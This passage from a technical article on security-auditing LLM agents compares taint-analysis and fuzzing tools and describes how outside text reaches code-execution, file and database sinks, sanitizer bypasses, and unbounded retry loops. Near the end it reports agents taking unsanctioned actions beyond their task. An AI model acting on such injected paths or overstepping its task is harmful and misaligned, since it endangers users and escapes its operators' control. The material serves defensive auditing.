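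The table appears to count the other 13 real paths as correct rejections. The second row has 263 candidates, of which the full system keeps 114 and discards 149. The table lists 145 of the discarded paths as correctly rejected, which leaves only 4 that could be real. But 36 of the 168 false alarms are still in the output, so at most 132 of the discarded paths can be false alarms, and the remaining 17 must be real. The third row has the same problem, with 10 real paths discarded and no misses listed.

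He and colleagues don't explain the difference. Reviewers may have applied a stricter definition in the later rows, for instance by no longer counting a path whose prompt an outsider can't influence. Some of the 95 would then never have been real, and tracing alone would be even less precise than the table shows. If all 95 were real, the full system kept 82 per cent of the real paths that tracing had found, rather than the 95 per cent implied by 4 misses.

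On that reading, about one in nine discarded paths was real. Checking each path was far more useful than checking who controls the prompt. The first check removed 121 false alarms and lost 10 real paths, while the second removed 11 false alarms and lost 7 real paths. The second check automates the rule about hard-coded prompts, which fails when outside text enters through a tool result or the conversation history.

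The model's judgements were fairly consistent. Three experts reviewed 100 sampled paths, and their verdicts agreed well with the model's (0.85 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement). Replacing the model with others left at least 91 per cent of the judgements unchanged. Even with these results, the model could be wrong about one in nine of the paths it discards, and different models can make the same mistake.

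An auditor who uses such a tool should therefore save the discarded paths and use the model's output only to decide which ones to read last.

Someone has to read the sanitizers, because a check on the route to the sink may not block it. Two of He and colleagues' case studies show this. A component of ComfyUI, a visual workflow program, runs Python code written by a model after checking it against a list of forbidden functions, but the list omitted some ways to write files. The coding tool gpt-engineer checked that a file path began with the permitted folder, but it did so before the operating system resolved the path, which could lead outside that folder.

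### LLMSmith and AgentFuzz

LLMSmith, an earlier step from 2024, searches for chains of function calls that lead from a framework's public functions to a sink, then tests applications with prompts. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) summarises what appear to be its early results, with 13 flaws in six frameworks. Of 51 applications tested, 17 were vulnerable, all but one of them to remote code execution.

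The method raises many false alarms because a chain of calls shows that one function can reach another, but not that an outsider's text passes between them. It also misses flaws where a variable decides at run time which function to call.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, approached the problem by running the agents. Their tool, AgentFuzz, is a fuzzer, a program that generates many inputs and watches what each one does. It has three phases:

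1. It finds call chains that end in a sink. A language model reads the names of the classes and functions on each chain and writes a request in plain English that should make the agent use them.
2. It runs the agent on these requests. A request scores well if its meaning fits the function that contains the sink and if execution came close to the sink.
3. It rewrites the best requests, either to make the model choose a different tool or to change an argument so that it satisfies a condition in the code. A separate check detects whether the flaw was triggered.

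One example shows why AgentFuzz can work where static tracing fails. An agent offers the model three search tools and calls the chosen one through a generic `run` function. One tool executes part of its argument as code, but only if the argument contains a certain label. A static analyser has to work out which tools `run` might refer to. AgentFuzz can use the tool's name to write a plausible request for it, then adjust the argument until it includes the label.

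AgentFuzz found 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 of the 20 popular open-source agents tested, and 23 of the flaws had received CVE identifiers by publication. Liu and colleagues report a precision of 100 per cent, 33 times that of LLMSmith, which puts LLMSmith at about 3 per cent on those agents. AgentFuzz's precision is perfect because it reports only flaws that it has triggered. Precision does not measure how many flaws the tool missed.

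He and colleagues ran both earlier tools on their 35 known flaws. Their published results break down as follows, counting only the cases that each tool was able to analyse:

| Type of flaw | TaintP2X | LLMSmith | AgentFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code or command injection | 18 of 22 | 17 of 22 | 3 of 4 |
| Database injection | 4 of 7 | None analysed | 3 of 3 |
| Reading or writing files | 4 of 4 | None analysed | 0 of 4 |
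| Requests to unintended addresses | 1 of 2 | None analysed | 1 of 1 |
| **Total** | **27 of 35** | **17 of 22** | **7 of 12** |

TaintP2X found 27 flaws, LLMSmith found 17 and AgentFuzz found 7, but most of TaintP2X's lead over LLMSmith comes from cases that LLMSmith couldn't analyse. On the 22 cases that both could analyse, TaintP2X found 18 and LLMSmith found 17. On the 12 cases that AgentFuzz could run, TaintP2X found 10 and AgentFuzz found 7, though that sample is very small.

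The tools also missed different flaws. LLMSmith found two that TaintP2X missed, and AgentFuzz found another two. Together the three tools found 31 of the 35 flaws, so a team that has the time gains more by running several tools than by looking for the best one.

### Agent Audit

Zhang and colleagues tested their scanner, Agent Audit, on their own benchmark of 22 code samples containing 42 flaws. Agent Audit found 40 of the flaws and raised 6 false alarms, for a precision of 87 per cent. Semgrep, a general-purpose scanner, found 10 and raised no false alarms.

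Only 19 of the 42 flaws involve injection or code execution. Another 9 concern MCP servers and other components, and 14 concern data and authentication, such as passwords left in files. Much of the advantage over Semgrep comes from flaws that a source-to-sink audit doesn't look for. In the published figures, Bandit, another general scanner, found 11 flaws and missed 26, so its recall of 29.7 per cent is measured against 37 flaws rather than the full 42.

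Agent Audit found all 19 injection flaws in its benchmark. It follows taint only within single functions, so each of those flaws must have been recognisable inside one function. The benchmark therefore can't show how many flaws this limit would cause the scanner to miss in a larger program, where the model call and the sink are often in different files. The same people also wrote the scanner's rules and the benchmark. Agent Audit did far worse when Lv and colleagues tried it on Langflow and Aider.

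### Why the scores can't be ranked

Agent Audit's recall of 95 per cent and TaintP2X's of 77 per cent can't be compared directly, because the two tools were tested on different flaws. A leaked password is much easier to recognise than a path through several functions.

LLMSmith's measured accuracy depends heavily on the test. In one study, it found 77 per cent of the known flaws it could analyse, most of them in frameworks. In another, which tested it on complete applications, about 3 per cent of its warnings were real. Both figures can be correct because the first measures recall and the second measures precision.

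Lists of known flaws are also incomplete because they contain only those that somebody has already found, often with a similar tool or by looking for a familiar pattern. If a project contains five flaws and the public databases list two, a tool that reports only those two has a measured recall of 100%. The researchers who confirm a tool's findings are often its developers, who may be more willing to accept doubtful findings.

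It would help to test every tool on the same cases. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) provides a possible shared test set, LiLCVE, which was used to test automatic repair. It contains 116 vulnerabilities, although all of them are known flaws.

An auditor can get a more relevant figure for a single release by adding a few flaws to a copy of the application and checking which ones the tool reports. If the tool misses a simple path from an email to a shell command, a clean result on the real code is weak evidence that the code has no such flaws.

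### Language models as auditors

A language model can also do the audit by reading the code, tracing the data and giving reasons for or against each path. In the 353-pair test of PRISM, the best model that judged whole paths without other help missed almost a third of the real ones.

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence from a related problem: finding agents that can repeat model or tool calls without an effective limit. Its scanner, IAL-Scan, finds candidates with ordinary static analysis, then uses a model to discard the harmless ones. In 264 projects, it found 340 candidates. The model kept 74, and two reviewers confirmed 68 of those as real.

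The static stage gave the same 340 candidates every time, but the pruning varied:

| Pruning model | Warnings kept | Of the 68 confirmed flaws |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, first run | 74 | 68 |
| GPT-5.5, second run | 73 | 64 |
| GPT-5.5, third run | 70 | 60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 131 | 47 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 136 | 41 |

The first row is perfect by construction, because the 68 are the real flaws that the first run kept. Two repeat runs with the same model lost 4 and 8 of them, and runs with other models lost between 14 and 27. The two models that kept the most warnings also lost the most real flaws, so a model that discards few warnings isn't necessarily safer.

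Hou and colleagues also tested a coding agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, without their static analysis. It found 50 of the 68 flaws but raised 140 warnings and used about 34 times as many tokens as IAL-Scan. It exceeded the three-minute limit or failed on 75 of the 264 projects, so it might have done better with more time. Asking the model about one file at a time, with long files cut short, found only 23 flaws. But these two methods uncovered 7 real flaws that IAL-Scan had missed.

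In tests by Lv and colleagues, AgentLens, which uses Claude Opus 4.6 inside a structured search, found 15 of 20 known OpenClaw flaws. The same model working alone found 0, 2 and 2 in three attempts. Newer models may well do better, but the gap suggests that giving the model specific paths to investigate helps a great deal.

Models look stronger at tracing in ordinary mobile apps. *Towards LLM-Enhanced Android Taint Analysis* (Miazzo, Alecci and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that explores decompiled Android apps with FlowDroid, an established taint tracker. On a public benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash found 95 per cent of the flows and FlowDroid found 42 per cent. The model was far better at finding implicit flows, which matter a great deal in agents. But a public benchmark's answers may have been in the model's training data.

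The same team then tested the method on five real apps. The model reported 17 flows that FlowDroid hadn't, of which 16 were real and one was invented. It also missed several that FlowDroid found. To guard against invented flows, Miazzo and colleagues ran the analysis several times and kept only the flows that appeared in most runs. They later noticed that this rule had removed some real flows. In an audit before release, it is better to keep a path that appears in any run and check it by hand.

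Running the code is another way to catch a model's mistakes. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a system in which models pick suspicious places in a program and a fuzzer tries to trigger a fault there. The system found 36 of 40 flaws in a benchmark of ordinary software, where the result of a run doesn't depend on how a model responds to a prompt.

None of these studies had human auditors search for the same flaws, so they give no human miss rate to compare with the tools' rates. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that ARTEMIS, an automated penetration tester, outperformed most human professionals on a live company network. That test involved attacking running systems, so it doesn't show how many paths a person misses when reading code.

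Most of the scores above depend on human judgement, because people decided which findings were real. Hou and colleagues' two reviewers initially agreed on 94.6 per cent of the scanner's findings and 92.1 per cent of the extra ones from the other methods. In the remaining cases, one trained reader saw a flaw and the other didn't. A release audit that relies on one reader has no second reader to check these judgements.

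### Harm spread over many steps

The method describes an exploit as a chain that ends in one privileged sink. In some failures, no single call is dangerous. Hou and colleagues found one in an NVIDIA sample assistant, which works roughly like this:

```
1  while True:
2      reply = model(messages, tools)
3      if reply.text or reply.tool_calls:
4          return reply
5      messages = messages + ["Please give an answer."]
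```

If the model returns nothing usable, the program makes the conversation longer and tries again, with no limit on the number of attempts. An outsider whose text prevents a usable reply could run up a large bill or keep the service busy. A scanner that looks for dangerous functions does not detect this problem, because the developer intended every call.

Such loops aren't rare. Hou and colleagues confirmed their 68 loops in 47 projects, out of 6,549 repositories. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* presents AgentDoS, a fuzzer that found 36 previously unknown resource-exhaustion flaws in 16 of 20 popular agents.

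An auditor can fit these cases into the method by listing repeated model calls as a sink and a limit on repetition as the control. Like any blocking control, the limit has to cover every route to the sink. For example, a cap of ten turns inside a helper agent doesn't stop an outer loop from restarting the helper forever.

Sequences of different tools are harder to audit. One tool may save a web page to a file, a second copy the file into a project, and a third run the project's tests. Each step can be legitimate on its own. With 10 tools and 6 steps, there are a million possible sequences, too many to examine one by one. AgentFuzz was designed to find flaws that a single prompt can trigger. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) tests for flaws that arise across several tools in one workflow.

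It's more practical to treat everything one tool writes as a source for every tool that can read it. The million sequences then reduce to at most 100 ordered pairs of tools, which an auditor can put in a table. Some of the paths in the table will never occur. The table also covers only the routes the auditor knows about. For example, two agents that share a folder may be connected even if neither program mentions the other.

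### Tools that frameworks register at run time

Static tracing can lose a path when a framework calls whichever tool the model names. TaintP2X has trouble when programs use similar techniques, such as loading modules by name at runtime or generating their own code.

Hou and colleagues measured how missing knowledge of a framework can affect accuracy. Of their 68 confirmed flaws, 45 were in projects using LangGraph or AutoGen, where the loop often exists only as a series of framework calls and doesn't appear as a loop in the application's code. IAL-Scan has built-in descriptions of eight frameworks. Without them, its final warnings rose from 74 to 276, but the number of real flaws among them fell from 68 to 61, so it raised more false alarms and also missed more flaws.

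These descriptions also need maintenance, because any new release can change how a framework selects tools. The scanner has no descriptions for frameworks outside these eight, including those that companies write for themselves.

When IAL-Scan can't identify a call's target, it records the target as unresolved. An auditor should do the same rather than guess. Starting the application in a test environment and printing the tools available to the model will usually settle most of these cases. The printed list won't include tools that appear only for certain customers or after a plugin update, so the auditor also has to read the conditions under which the program registers tools.

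### Harm in the text itself

Larkfield's auditor recorded the risk of a false answer to a customer as a separate path. Many other harms have the same form, such as a biased summary of a job application or bad medical advice based on a planted web page.

When text such as advice could cause harm, the method can identify who might cause it but can rarely show that a control blocks it. To show that, the auditor has to check whether any value the control lets through is harmful. Code can make this check for a shell command or a payment. Whether a paragraph of advice is harmful depends on whether it is true and who reads it, which a program can't check reliably. A second model can attempt the check, but it is a probabilistic control.

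Almost every assistant that answers questions from outside text therefore has a surviving path of this kind. That verdict is correct but doesn't help a team choose between two designs. For that choice, it is more useful to measure how often answers are wrong with and without planted text. Hou and colleagues similarly exclude agents that stay within their limits but make no real progress, because the lack of progress isn't visible in the code.

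### Agents that exceed their task

An agent can also take actions nobody asked for when none of its input comes from an outsider. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 agent runs (about 8 per cent). That rate is weak evidence about other agents or tasks.

A source-to-sink audit of such a run could find every path closed. If the only text in the prompt comes from the developer and an authorised user, the auditor refutes link one and stops. The verdict would be right about injection, but the audit would miss what the agent did.

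One possible fix is to treat the model itself as a source. This is the fresh-source convention without TaintP2X's check for outside influence, so the first three links hold for every model call. The auditor assumes that any reply may be hostile, as in Brauchler's thought experiment, and works out what such a reply could make the program do.

The change affects closed paths differently, depending on why they were closed:

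| Why the path was closed | Verdict with the model as the source |
|---|---|
| No outsider can write the source | Open again |
| The program removes the outsider's text before the call | Open again |
| The program rejects every call to the tool | Still closed |
| The credential doesn't permit the action | Still closed, if the agent can't obtain a broader one |
| The writer could do the same thing without the application | Needs a new judgement |

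Larkfield's assistant does well on this test. The fixed recipient, the customer's own database role, the warehouse check on refunds and the escaping in the staff console all work no matter what the model requests or why. A nightly job with a hard-coded prompt and an administrator's password would do badly, even if its prompt could never contain untrusted text.

The repair is only partial because of link six. With the model as the source, the auditor has to compare the sink's authority with what the user's request authorises, which changes from one request to the next. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder. That task includes deleting temporary files but not the only copy of a report. Both deletions use the same function and permission, and nothing in the code distinguishes them.

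A program could try to derive the limits from each request, as Progent does by having a model write the rules, but those rules may be wrong in the same way as the agent's understanding of the task. Limits that the developer sets in advance are more dependable but coarser. They can keep the agent inside one folder or make every deletion reversible for 30 days, but they don't identify which files the agent should have left alone.

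The inventory of sinks also becomes less reliable when an agent has a shell. An outsider's text can usually take effect only through the tools the program offers, but an agent with a shell can write new programs, use any password it finds on the machine and contact any server the network allows. A list of named tools will leave out most of what the agent's environment permits, all of which the auditor has to treat as a sink.
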